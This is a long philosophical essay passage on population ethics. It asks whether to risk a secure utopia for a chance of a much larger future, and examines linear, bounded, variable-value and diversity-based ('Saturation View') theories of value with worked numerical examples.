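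They disagree only when getting a larger future requires risking survival. Even then, a linear theorist should look for a safer way to get it. If another century of research would raise the odds in the standard gamble from 10% to 11%, the gamble's expected value would rise from 2 to 2.2, and the delay would lose almost no value. So a linear theorist should take the gamble right away only if the odds can't be improved or the offer is about to expire.

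### Repeating the gamble

If the gamble succeeds, a linear theorist may face the same choice again on a larger scale, and by the same reasoning she should accept again. Each round doubles expected value and cuts the chance of survival to a tenth, so after n rounds expected value is 2^n times its starting value and the chance that anyone is left is 0.1^n.

| Rounds | Utopias if every round succeeds | Chance of survival | Expected value |
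|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 2 | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 32 |
| 10 | about 10^13 | 1 in 10 billion | 1,024 |

The best-known discussion of such a game is *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an interview that the economist Tyler Cowen recorded in 2022 with the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, and felt very strongly that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

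Bankman-Fried raised some caveats but did not turn the game down. Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. The St. Petersburg paradox is an old puzzle about a game that has infinite expected value but nearly always pays very little. Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". The terms are worse than in the standard gamble, because each round multiplies expected value by only 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 Earths and the chance of survival is 0.12%.

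The exchange became notorious after FTX collapsed and a court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduced a report that Judge Kaplan had described Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life". The judge also pointed out that the money Bankman-Fried had spent was not his to use. That is a reason not to gamble with other people's property or lives, even if value were linear.

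A linear theorist has several possible replies to the repeated gamble. One is that the game has to end. Bankman-Fried's first caveat was that a second Earth in the same universe might not double the value, because humanity might have colonised it anyway. In the standard gamble, seventeen wins would fill all 10^22 or so reachable stars, leaving none to win. But this limit comes much too late to reassure anyone who disliked the first round, because by then the chance of survival is one in 10^17, even though the expected value is about 100,000 utopias.

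Another reply is that nobody should trust the odds. Bankman-Fried himself asked how one would know that the game was as described. This matters a lot in Cowen's version, where an error of one percentage point removes the whole gain. It matters less in the standard gamble, which is still worth taking at any chance above 5%, but errors compound. If the true chance is 4%, each round multiplies expected value by 0.8, and ten rounds reduce it to about 0.11. This seems a good reason to be wary of such offers in practice, but it doesn't help with the hypothetical case, in which we know the odds.

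The linear theorist can also accept the result and reply that we can't imagine how much better ten trillion utopias are than one, so we underrate a tiny chance of getting them. That may be true of the tenth round, but it is less convincing for the first, where the prize is only two trillion people and most of us already want to refuse.

If the game could go on forever, a linear theorist would have no best plan. Any plan to stop after some number of rounds is worse than a plan to play one more, but a plan never to stop leads to extinction with certainty. Bankman-Fried conceded that expected values cause problems when infinities are involved, and said that he didn't know the right framework for such cases.

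### How large the prize could be

The figures for potential lives assume that humanity will last long enough to reach them. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad questions this assumption while granting the linear theorist's ethics. In his simplest model, each century of human existence is worth a fixed amount v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a 20% risk per century, which is close to several well-known estimates for this century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

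In this model, reducing the present century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. Even eliminating the risk completely gains no more than one century's worth of value, because the danger returns in the next century. Thorstad then lets the value of each century grow over time. The table shows what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, measured in present centuries:

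| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

We would expect a civilisation that expands in every direction at a constant speed to grow cubically. This growth makes survival much more valuable, but only if existential risk is low. This is awkward for people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

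They can reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high but will soon fall. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the same cut is worth 160 centuries even without growth. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity probably won't survive the period anyway.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so quickly. Some people hope that humanity will become more united, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply their stake in its survival by twenty at most. Others hope that settling space will protect us. It would help against asteroids, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Toby Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand over the next century and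 total existential risk at one in six. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period, so his case against the hypothesis is incomplete.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks whether anything we do now will still make a difference in the far future. He compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on reducing existential risk. He values the public health spending at 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes, very conservatively, that spending the money on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14.

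From then on, events that would cancel the difference occur at a constant yearly rate r. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money had helped to save. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. The chance that the effect lasts for t years is e^(−rt), so the expected benefit is

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and V(t) is the value per year of having a civilisation at time t.

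In one version of the model, humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people. Reducing existential risk then beats public health if r is below about 0.0135% per year. In the other version, humanity stays on Earth and r has to be below about 0.0000012%. Tarsney thinks it plausible but not obvious that r is below the first threshold, and considers the second extremely demanding.

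The value of an expanding civilisation grows with the cube of time, but the chance that our influence lasts falls exponentially, and that fall eventually outweighs the growth. If r, the rate of the fall, is one in 100,000 per year, nearly all the expected benefit comes within one or two million years. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could travel 100,000 light years in a million years, enough to cross most of the Milky Way. They would reach almost all of the 20 billion galaxies too late to add much to the expected benefit.

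Tarsney replies that nobody knows r, and that this uncertainty helps the case for reducing existential risk. Suppose we give space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million per year. Even with his pessimistic figures for everything else, reducing existential risk is then at least 47 times as good as public health. The same reasoning counters Thorstad's argument, since a small chance of a short and final time of perils can dominate the expected value. But it relies on very small probabilities of enormous gains, which Tarsney finds uncomfortable.

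Lock-in is another way for effects to last. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen worried that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions would fade over time, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. He thought artificial general intelligence could enforce institutions indefinitely, or settled star systems could be so easy to defend that no one could dislodge their owners. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

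None of this changes what the linear view implies about the standard gamble as MacAskill describes it. Common-sense utopia lasts five billion years, and to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, it would need a risk of extinction below about one in 70 million per century. In calling this option secure, MacAskill therefore already assumes that the dangerous period is over. Since twenty such utopias could fit inside the solar system, the gamble doesn't depend on reaching distant galaxies. Thorstad and Tarsney mainly give us reason to doubt that the existence of 10^22 stars is enough to give any plan available today astronomical expected value.

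### Whether it is good to create happy people

A more basic objection is that adding happy people doesn't make the world better. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, adapts the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are in favour of making people happy but, with some restrictions, neutral about making happy people. On this view, which Roberts calls restricted neutrality, human extinction makes things neither better nor worse, other things equal. What matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist.

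Under neutrality, the nineteen additional utopias count for nothing, so the standard gamble has no appeal. If extinction would kill everyone now alive, we should clearly refuse. But in MacAskill and finm's version, which spares everyone now alive, neutrality gives us hardly any reason to prefer common-sense utopia to the gamble, or even to a painless end to humanity after a few centuries. Someone who wants to protect the secure future because of the lives in it therefore needs a view other than neutrality.

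The Center for Reducing Suffering asks us to imagine a population in which everyone strongly prefers not to have children. If it would be wrong to override their wishes for the sake of countless happy generations, the centre argues, creating happy people can't be that important. A linear theorist can answer that people have a right to decide whether to have children, and that this right limits what we may do to bring about a better world. That right might also forbid imposing the gamble on people who don't want it.

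It is unclear how many people share the intuition of neutrality. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* quotes MacAskill's summary of a survey in which participants were as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. But the *Critique* argues that significant asymmetries have popular support.

Mogensen thinks that neutrality can't be right as a claim about which outcomes are better. His argument uses four outcomes. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, negative numbers are lives not worth living, and a dash means that the person never exists. (The names are added here.)

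| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bob | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Cat | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dan | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare. C and D contain the same people and the same total welfare, so a utilitarian should think D is as good as C. (Anyone who gives Bob's misery more weight can raise Cat's welfare above 6 until D is at least as good as C.) So D is at least as good as B, and if B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D differs from A only in that Cat exists and is happy, and according to neutrality this doesn't make the outcome better. The defender of neutrality must therefore deny that B is better than A. That means denying that it would be an improvement to spare Bob a life not worth living and create two people with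 good lives, which Mogensen finds absurd.

One objection is that how outcomes compare depends on which others are available, so we can't chain the comparisons together. Mogensen replies that the outcomes could come about by chance, without being options for anyone, and we could still ask which was better. Another response to the argument is to treat neutrality as a claim about duty. Perhaps we have no obligation to create happy people, even though the world would be better with them in it. This avoids the argument but concedes that the larger future is better.

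Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. Some conclude that extinction would be desirable, since any long future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones can't make up for them. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argues that this misunderstands the neutrality involved. Adding a happy life might make an outcome neither better nor worse without leaving its value exactly the same, in which case we can't count happy lives as zero when adding up an outcome's value.

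That version of neutrality faces what the philosopher John Broome calls the greediness objection, which Frick discusses. Suppose we add a million happy people and also do some harm to those who already exist. If the addition were truly neutral, the result should be worse because of the harm. But if the addition only makes the two outcomes hard to compare, the combined change may also be neither better nor worse, despite the harm.

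These problems make it hard to defend the view that the nineteen extra utopias add nothing, but they don't show that the twentieth adds as much as the first, as the linear view requires.

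## Limits on value: when more of the same stops counting

Someone can accept that every happy life makes the world better and still think that each one adds less than the one before. If the additions shrink fast enough, total value never passes some fixed limit, however many utopias there are. This bounded view lets people refuse the standard gamble without giving up expected-value reasoning or saying that the nineteen extra utopias are worth nothing.

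### A cap on total value

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a simple version, bounded total utilitarianism. We add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function to the sum:

V = f(total wellbeing).

The function f rises with total wellbeing, so more wellbeing is always better, but f never exceeds an upper limit. For good futures, f is also concave, so each extra unit of wellbeing adds less value than the one before.

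To apply this to the standard gamble, let x be the amount of wellbeing, measured in common-sense utopias, and let

v(x) = x / (x + 0.25).

This curve starts at 0, reaches half its cap at a quarter of a utopia and then climbs slowly towards 1. One common-sense utopia scores 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is also Forethought's illustrative score. The 20-fold future scores 20/20.25 = 0.988. A 10% chance of it is worth 0.099, about an eighth of what the secure future is worth, so anyone with these values should refuse the gamble. The break-even probability is 81%, compared with 5% on a linear view.

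The cap also blocks the slide from one gamble to the next. Someone who already had 20 utopias would need a 98.8% chance of 400 before staking them. Forethought mentions this kind of benefit too: on a bounded view, nobody has to pay indefinitely large amounts to play the St. Petersburg game. (Such extreme caution has a price of its own, since it means giving up enormous gains to avoid small risks.)

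Like the square-root view, bounded total utilitarianism ranks outcomes in the same order as the total view. It therefore implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very well-off people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

### Variable-value views

Variable-value views put the limit on numbers instead. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, trace the idea to Thomas Hurka in 1983 and mention Yew-Kwang Ng's later version from 1989. In its basic form, the value of a population is

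V = Q × g(N),

where Q is average welfare, N is the number of people and g is a concave function with a cap. For small populations g can be nearly straight, and the view resembles total utilitarianism. For very large ones g is almost flat, so only the average matters.

Suppose g is the curve above, with N measured in utopia-sized populations, and the average utopian has a welfare of 10. Common-sense utopia then scores 8 and the 20-fold future scores 9.88, so the gamble fares exactly as badly as before. But no number of lives at a welfare of 1 can score more than 1, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

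Adding a person raises g(N) slightly but may lower Q, the average welfare. On this curve, adding someone to common-sense utopia makes things worse if their welfare is below 80% of the average, even if they are very happy and harm nobody.

Spears and Stefánsson turn this into a test of how fast the curve can flatten. They assume that adding one typical professor from a rich country to all the people who ever live should not make the world worse, and that the future will be long and prosperous, which makes the professor worse off than the average person who ever lives. In one of their examples, value grows with the number of people raised to a power, N^α. If two trillion people ever live, α must be at least 0.67 if the average person is three times as well off as the professor, and at least 0.80 if the average person is five times as well off.

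Whether we should take the standard gamble depends on which of these numbers we use. With α = 0.67, the 20-fold future is worth 7.4 common-sense utopias, so the break-even probability is 13% and we should decline. With α = 0.80, it is worth 11, so the break-even probability is 9% and we should accept. A curve of this kind has no cap, but Spears and Stefánsson have a similar argument for any concave g. If the average person is ten times as well off as the least happy person we are sure it is fine to add, ten trillion people are better than ten billion who are each roughly ten times happier. So defenders of variable-value views must either let value keep growing almost in proportion to size or accept that adding a happy professor can make the world worse.

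### Where to put the cap

A bounded view supports refusing the gamble only if common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit on value. But as Forethought points out, if today's world were also close to that limit, we would have little to gain by avoiding existential catastrophe, and this case for longtermism would disappear.

Both conditions are easy to meet. Common-sense utopia contains about 5 × 10^18 lives, while only about 10^11 people have lived so far. Even if all of them had been as happy as the utopians, their lives would score less than one ten-millionth on the curve above. The point at which value reaches half its cap could be more than 100,000 times lower, and human history would still score under 1%. The two conditions don't determine where in this range the halfway point should be.

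The intuition against gambling doesn't settle the question either. If Earth had a population of ten billion for a billion years, all as happy as the people in common-sense utopia, there would be 10^17 lives, a fiftieth as many as in common-sense utopia. This future scores 0.074 on the curve. A 10% chance of common-sense utopia, with extinction otherwise, scores 0.08, so the curve ranks that gamble above the happy Earth. Yet giving up the happy Earth for that chance seems about as reckless as the standard gamble.

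We could lower the half-way point by a factor of 50. The billion-year Earth would then score 0.8, and the new curve would rule out the gamble. But the same problem would arise for a happy Earth that lasts 20 million years. After four such adjustments, the 10^11 people who have lived so far would score a third of the cap if they had all been that happy, which would leave little room for a better future to score higher.

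I think a fixed cap on value has a more serious problem than vagueness about the number. People seem reluctant to stake a flourishing world on a one-in-ten chance of a bigger one, whatever the size of the world they start with. Such a cap can explain that reluctance at only one scale. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the cap were just above the wellbeing that a civilisation around one star can produce before the star dies.

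### How a large universe could undo the cap

A second objection is about what the cap applies to, not whether there is one. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, any alien civilisations count towards it too. Forethought argues that the universe probably contains a vast number of them, so humanity can move the total only a short way along the curve. Over a short enough stretch, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so in practice someone with a bounded view should treat value as linear.

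The curve x/(x + 0.25) illustrates this argument. Suppose that others already enjoy 10^6 utopias' worth of wellbeing, whatever we do. The secure future takes the total to 1,000,001 and raises its value by about 2.5 × 10^-13. The larger future takes the total to 1,000,020 and raises its value by about 5 × 10^-12, which is 19.9996 times as much. A 10% chance of the larger gain is worth about twice the smaller one, so we should now accept the gamble.

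For this curve, a background of B utopias has the same effect on our choices as moving the half-way point from 0.25 to B + 0.25:

| Utopias elsewhere | Gain from the larger future, relative to the secure one | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 81% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 5.0% |

The gamble breaks even if there are about 18 utopias elsewhere, so the argument doesn't depend on the universe being full of life. If the wellbeing elsewhere were infinite, the total would already be at the cap, and nothing we did would matter.

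Variable-value views face a similar result, and here there is a proof. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that as the unaffected population grows, these views come to agree with a critical-level view. On that view, adding a group of people is worth

(number of people added) × (their average welfare − c),

where c is the average welfare of the unaffected population. This is linear in the number of people added. The shape of g makes no difference in the limit, because with a huge background the newcomers change g even less than they change the average. The proof covers the relative sizes of differences in value as well as their order, so it carries over to expected values.

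Whether the standard gamble is worth taking then depends on how well off the others are. If their average welfare is zero, the larger future adds 20 times as much as the secure one, so we should gamble. If they are better off than our utopians would be, either future would lower the average, so extinction would be better than both.

Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how a large background affects average utilitarianism, the view that only average welfare matters. They ask how much average welfare people alive now should give up for each unit of reduction in the probability of a catastrophe. In their example, ten billion people are alive now with an average welfare of 1, and 10^17 people with a welfare of 2 will exist later if there is no catastrophe. With nobody in the background, people alive now should give up about 2. With 10^13 background lives at a welfare of zero, the figure is about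 4,000, and with 10^20 it is about 20 million, almost exactly what the critical-level view implies. A big universe can therefore make these views favour survival much more strongly, and can also make them favour larger gambles.

### Ancient fish and distant aliens

Many people's first reaction is that the value of ancient societies or alien civilisations is irrelevant to what it is best to do today, and Forethought calls it absurd to think otherwise.

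Tarsney and Thomas give estimates that illustrate the complaint. They calculate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the last 500 million years. Suppose these animals' average welfare was zero. On the variable-value view above, whether we should risk humanity's future in the standard gamble would then depend on whether prehistoric fish could feel anything. If only the mammals count, they are equivalent in number to 0.13 common-sense utopias, the break-even probability is 74%, and we should refuse the gamble. If all vertebrates count, they are equivalent to 100 utopias, the break-even probability is 5.9%, and we should accept it.

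We could give simple animals less weight. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces their effective number to about 10^13. This is still, as they note, about a thousand times the present human population, but it is negligible beside the 5 × 10^18 lives in common-sense utopia. In the standard gamble, the objection would therefore have to rely on aliens, or on giving each fish at least about 18% of the weight of a human. Tarsney and Thomas do give some reason to expect that aliens, if they exist, are out of reach. The universe appears to be at least 154 times larger than the part we can reach, so if life arises independently in many places, more than 99% of it should be beyond our influence.

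Dependence on distant lives also leaves us open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in an earlier version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian, everyone in Andromeda is a total utilitarian, and the two galaxies can exchange only messages. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof, which would push us towards acting like total utilitarians. On the variable-value view above, with no other background population, about 90 quintillion such animals would be enough for us to accept the standard gamble.

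Still, it isn't always absurd to care what else exists. Human extinction seems worse if we are the only civilisation in the universe than if there are a million others much like ours. A defender of a bounded view can say that diminishing value implies this. But the same reasoning makes a 90% risk of extinction easier to justify.

### The shape of the curve

The large-universe argument relies on the claim that a curve is almost straight over the short stretch we can affect. This is true of x/(x + 0.25), but a simple calculation shows that it isn't true of every bounded curve. Take

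v(x) = 1 − exp(−kx), with k = 1.61.

Each further utopia now adds a fifth as much value as the one before. Common-sense utopia still scores 0.8, and the 20-fold future scores almost exactly 1, or 1.25 times as much. As in the earlier case where each utopia added 90% as much as the last, B utopias elsewhere reduce the value of everything we could add equally, here by a factor of exp(−kB). The ratio between our two futures therefore stays at 1.25 whatever B is, and the break-even probability stays at 80%.

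The curve tanh(kx), with k = 1.10, also gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.8. With no background the ratio is again 1.25, but with a large background it falls to 1.125 and the break-even probability rises from 80% to 89%, which makes the gamble look slightly worse. This is a problem for the objection, because tanh is Forethought's own example of a bounded function.

The approximation works only if the slope hardly changes over the stretch we can affect, and the slope can change a lot even when that stretch is short compared with the total. After a million utopias, one more reduces the slope of x/(x + 0.25) by about 0.0002%, but it reduces the slope of the exponential curve by 80% and that of the tanh curve by 89%.

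The scale at which the curve bends matters as well as its shape. If the exponential curve bends much more slowly, say as 1 − exp(−x/1,000,000), then twenty utopias are worth 19.9998 times as much as one, and we should gamble even if nobody else exists. So the objection works against curves that flatten gradually and against any smooth curve that bends only at a cosmic scale, but not against a curve that flattens exponentially and bends at the scale of common-sense utopia.

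Tarsney and Thomas's proof doesn't rule out this escape, because it concerns averages and not a function of total wellbeing. They found that another family of views, which give people less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else, depends on how quickly the weights fall. If the weights level off above zero, a large background population makes the view agree with total utilitarianism. If they shrink geometrically towards zero, the view still disagrees with total utilitarianism and gives the worse-off something close to absolute priority, so a tiny benefit to them can outweigh an enormous benefit to people who are only slightly better off.

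The exponential curve also has strange implications. If a million utopias existed elsewhere, the value of everything humanity could add would shrink by a factor of about 10^699,000. That wouldn't change which of our options is best, but it is hard to believe that losing common-sense utopia would matter so little. Extended below zero, the curve also makes very bad totals count for exponentially more.

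Uncertainty weakens the objection even for the gradual curve. Suppose we aren't sure whether a million utopias exist elsewhere or none. On x/(x + 0.25), securing common-sense utopia adds 0.8 if we are alone, but only 2.5 × 10^-13 if we are not. This difference is so large that we should refuse the standard gamble if we give the possibility that we are alone a probability of more than about one in three trillion. Tarsney and Thomas state their result about gambles for cases where a large background is certain to exist, and nobody can be nearly that sure about alien utopias.

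### Counting only the difference humanity makes

Another reply is to take a difference-making view, which caps the value of what humanity adds instead of the value of the whole universe. Applying v only to humanity's contribution gives common-sense utopia 0.8 and the 20-fold future 0.988 whatever aliens do, so we should refuse the gamble. The cap still has to be fairly low, because on a curve of the form x/(x + c), refusing makes sense only if value reaches half its cap at fewer than 18 utopias.

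Forethought objects that these views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Choosing the dominated option seems very hard to justify if all we care about is how good things turn out.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens have 19 utopias and a 50% chance that they have none, and we have to choose a plan before we find out. The steady plan adds one utopia in either case. The all-or-nothing plan adds 20 if the aliens have none, and nothing if they have 19.

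| Plan | Total if aliens have none | Total if aliens have 19 | Difference-making score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 20 | 0.80 |
| All-or-nothing | 20 | 19 | 0.49 |

Both plans give a 50% chance of 20 utopias. But the all-or-nothing plan guarantees at least 19, while the steady plan has a 50% chance of leaving the universe with only one. The all-or-nothing plan therefore dominates, but the difference-making view ranks it lower.

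A defender can reply that if the all-or-nothing plan fails, humanity is gone, and nineteen alien utopias don't make up for that. This reply is reasonable from someone who values human culture for its own sake, but much less convincing from someone who started from the view that happy lives matter equally wherever they are.

A related proposal is to count only our causal future, the part of the universe our actions can still affect. This excludes prehistoric fish and unreachable aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it gives up the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better. They also show how it can bring people with exactly the same values into conflict.

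In their example, Ann and Ben (names added) each want the highest average welfare in their own causal future. Ann chooses first. She can create one person with welfare 0, who will be gone before Ben chooses, or one with welfare −1, who will live later. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben no longer counts that person, so he creates the one at 6, and Ann's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to count that person, so he creates the three at 5, and Ann's average is 3.5. She therefore chooses the life at −1 just to influence Ben. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

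Tarsney and Thomas add that most choices leave many lives in our causal future unaffected, such as those of nearly all the wild animals of the next century, so these lives also count as background. This is a weak objection to the standard gamble, which concerns the whole of humanity's future. Their conservative estimate for those animals is 10^14 vertebrates, again a tiny number beside 5 × 10^18.

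If the only aim is to stop distant aliens from affecting the choice, the exponential curve has smaller drawbacks. Applied to total wellbeing, it ranks our options the same way whatever the background wellbeing that our choice doesn't affect, provided that the amount of it is independent of how our gambles turn out. Because the curve always rises with the total, it also satisfies stochastic dominance. In the example above, it gives the steady plan 0.9 and the all-or-nothing plan almost exactly 1.

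But it worsens the problem of where to put the cap. On the exponential curve, the happy Earth that lasts a billion years scores only 0.03. Giving it up for a 10% chance of common-sense utopia would be about two and a half times as good as keeping it.

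## Diversity: whether new kinds of life add more than copies

A cap on total wellbeing treats all happiness alike. If common-sense utopia is already near the cap, a copy of it and a new kind of civilisation whose people are just as happy would both add almost nothing. Someone who cares little about the copy but a great deal about the new civilisation could instead apply a separate cap to each kind of life, so that copies soon count for less while new kinds of life count in full.

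Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, develops a theory of this sort. It starts by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ widely in body, personality, interests and achievements. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. In a shorter version of the paper, he compares a future with only one kind of life to a song with only one note.

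### Why most theories rank the copies higher

Nearly all theories of population ethics accept two principles:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first and someone is better off, the first is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose the world Variety contains three people with welfare 10, 9 and 8. If we raise the second and third to 10 and leave the people as different from each other as before, Pareto implies that the world has improved. Homogeneity contains three copies of the first person, all at 10, so Anonymity implies that it is as good as the improved world. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. Total and average utilitarians agree, and egalitarians have no objection because the copies are equally well off.

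The same reasoning applies to resources. If one kind of life produces more welfare per unit of matter and energy than any other, every unit that goes to a different kind is partly wasted. The best future then consists of as many copies of that life as physics allows. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He thinks digital minds could make it a practical question, because a civilisation could search for the most efficient mind and copy it exactly. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that several kinds of life might tie as the most efficient. A total utilitarian would then be indifferent between a mixture of them and a monoculture.

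Another reader doubted that the copies could be so well off. The best-off person in Variety has friends who don't exist in Homogeneity, so the copies' friendships would be fake. If friendship between clones is worth less than friendship between different people, a total utilitarian should copy whole communities instead of individuals. A comment on MacAskill's replies to his critics suggests that endless copies of an improved Earth seem much less disturbing than endless copies of one person. The prize in the standard gamble could be twenty similar utopias, each with many different cultures.

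### Whether variety is good in itself

The idea that variety matters is old. Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz all discussed why a perfectly good creator would make many kinds of being and not just the best kind. MacAskill also quotes *Value is Fragile*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagined a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, and replays a single optimised experience until the end of time.

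MacAskill's main argument starts from choices within one life. Suppose you could live for an extremely long time and either repeat your best possible moment over and over or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. He thinks most people would choose the range, even if the repeated moment were guaranteed never to become boring. One way to make ethics impartial is to judge an outcome by how good it would be to live through every life in it. On this approach, if variety matters within a life, it should also matter across lives.

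*Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that simple pleasures may add up when people repeat them, while discoveries and creations may not. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once. Watching a great film twice with amnesia in between is less clearly twice as good, and a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again seems to have suffered something awful. The distinction resembles Hurka's principle that the first ascent of a mountain is worth the most. A commenter noted that the argument from single lives can also favour sameness. People often want to keep one religion throughout their lives, so someone who imagined living every life in turn might want everyone to share it.

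In a comment on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), Paolo Lammens argued that the intuition against Homogeneity counts monotony twice. In Lammens's view, we can't imagine never getting bored, so we mark Homogeneity down for boredom that its welfare figures already include. Another commenter, JKM, tested the intuition on suffering. JKM preferred a future containing only one kind of torture to one that alternated it with a slightly worse kind, because the first involved less suffering, and saw no value in the variety.

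Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making some people's lives worse without making anyone's life better. Thornley cited *Deep Utopia*, where Bostrom asks how good a utopia is to live in, as opposed to how interesting it is to look at. MacAskill replied that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, and that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their benefits to people. He added that the same objection could be made to variety within a single life, since any lesser moment could have been replaced by the best one.

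The first reply is fair, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a future's value depends only on how well it goes for the people in it. The second is weaker because the people who are worse off in Variety get nothing in return, unlike someone who gives up a perfect moment for a richer life.

### Exact copies

Copying also raises the question of whether two identical brains have two experiences or share one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that they have two Duplication and the view that they share one Unification. If Unification is true, twenty exact copies of a utopia contain no more happiness than one, so even a total utilitarian should refuse to risk a good future for the copies.

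Bostrom argues for Duplication, the view that two brains in the same state have two experiences. Under Unification, they share one experience, so we could copy a brain in severe pain without adding any pain to the world. If the universe is infinite, chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible human experience would then exist whatever we did, so nothing we did could cause pain or pleasure. Whether your brain produced any experience would also depend on brains in other galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

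Someone can accept that a copy contains a second experience and still doubt that the second adds as much value as the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that all humans live in a simulation, of which 100 identical copies are running. The organisation that maintains them is short of money. It can either keep one copy for certain or take a bet with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of saving none. Each option saves one copy on average. Dai would keep the one copy and guesses that most people would too. This choice closely resembles the standard gamble, with exact copies as the prize.

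One commenter imagined that somebody else was certain to keep 50 more copies running. It might then seem reasonable to be indifferent between Dai's two options, but the commenter still thought either was better than switching off all 100, which suggests that copies add something.

MacAskill takes a middle position. On his theory, a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first, and so does a life that differs only in the colour of some background object. He considered basing the theory on Unification, but then an exact copy of a life would add no value, while a life with a trivial difference would count in full. The best future might then be a vast number of almost identical lives.

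### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View places every possible type of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience's type includes whether it is joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex, and what it is about, but not its welfare level (how good it is). MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each happy experience sends current to the light above its own colour and to those nearby. More current always makes a spot on the wheel brighter, but each addition has a smaller effect, and the brightness never exceeds a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel.

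In the formal version, each experience i has a type tᵢ and a welfare level uᵢ. The positive intensity at a point s in the landscape is the sum over all experiences with positive welfare:

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ)).

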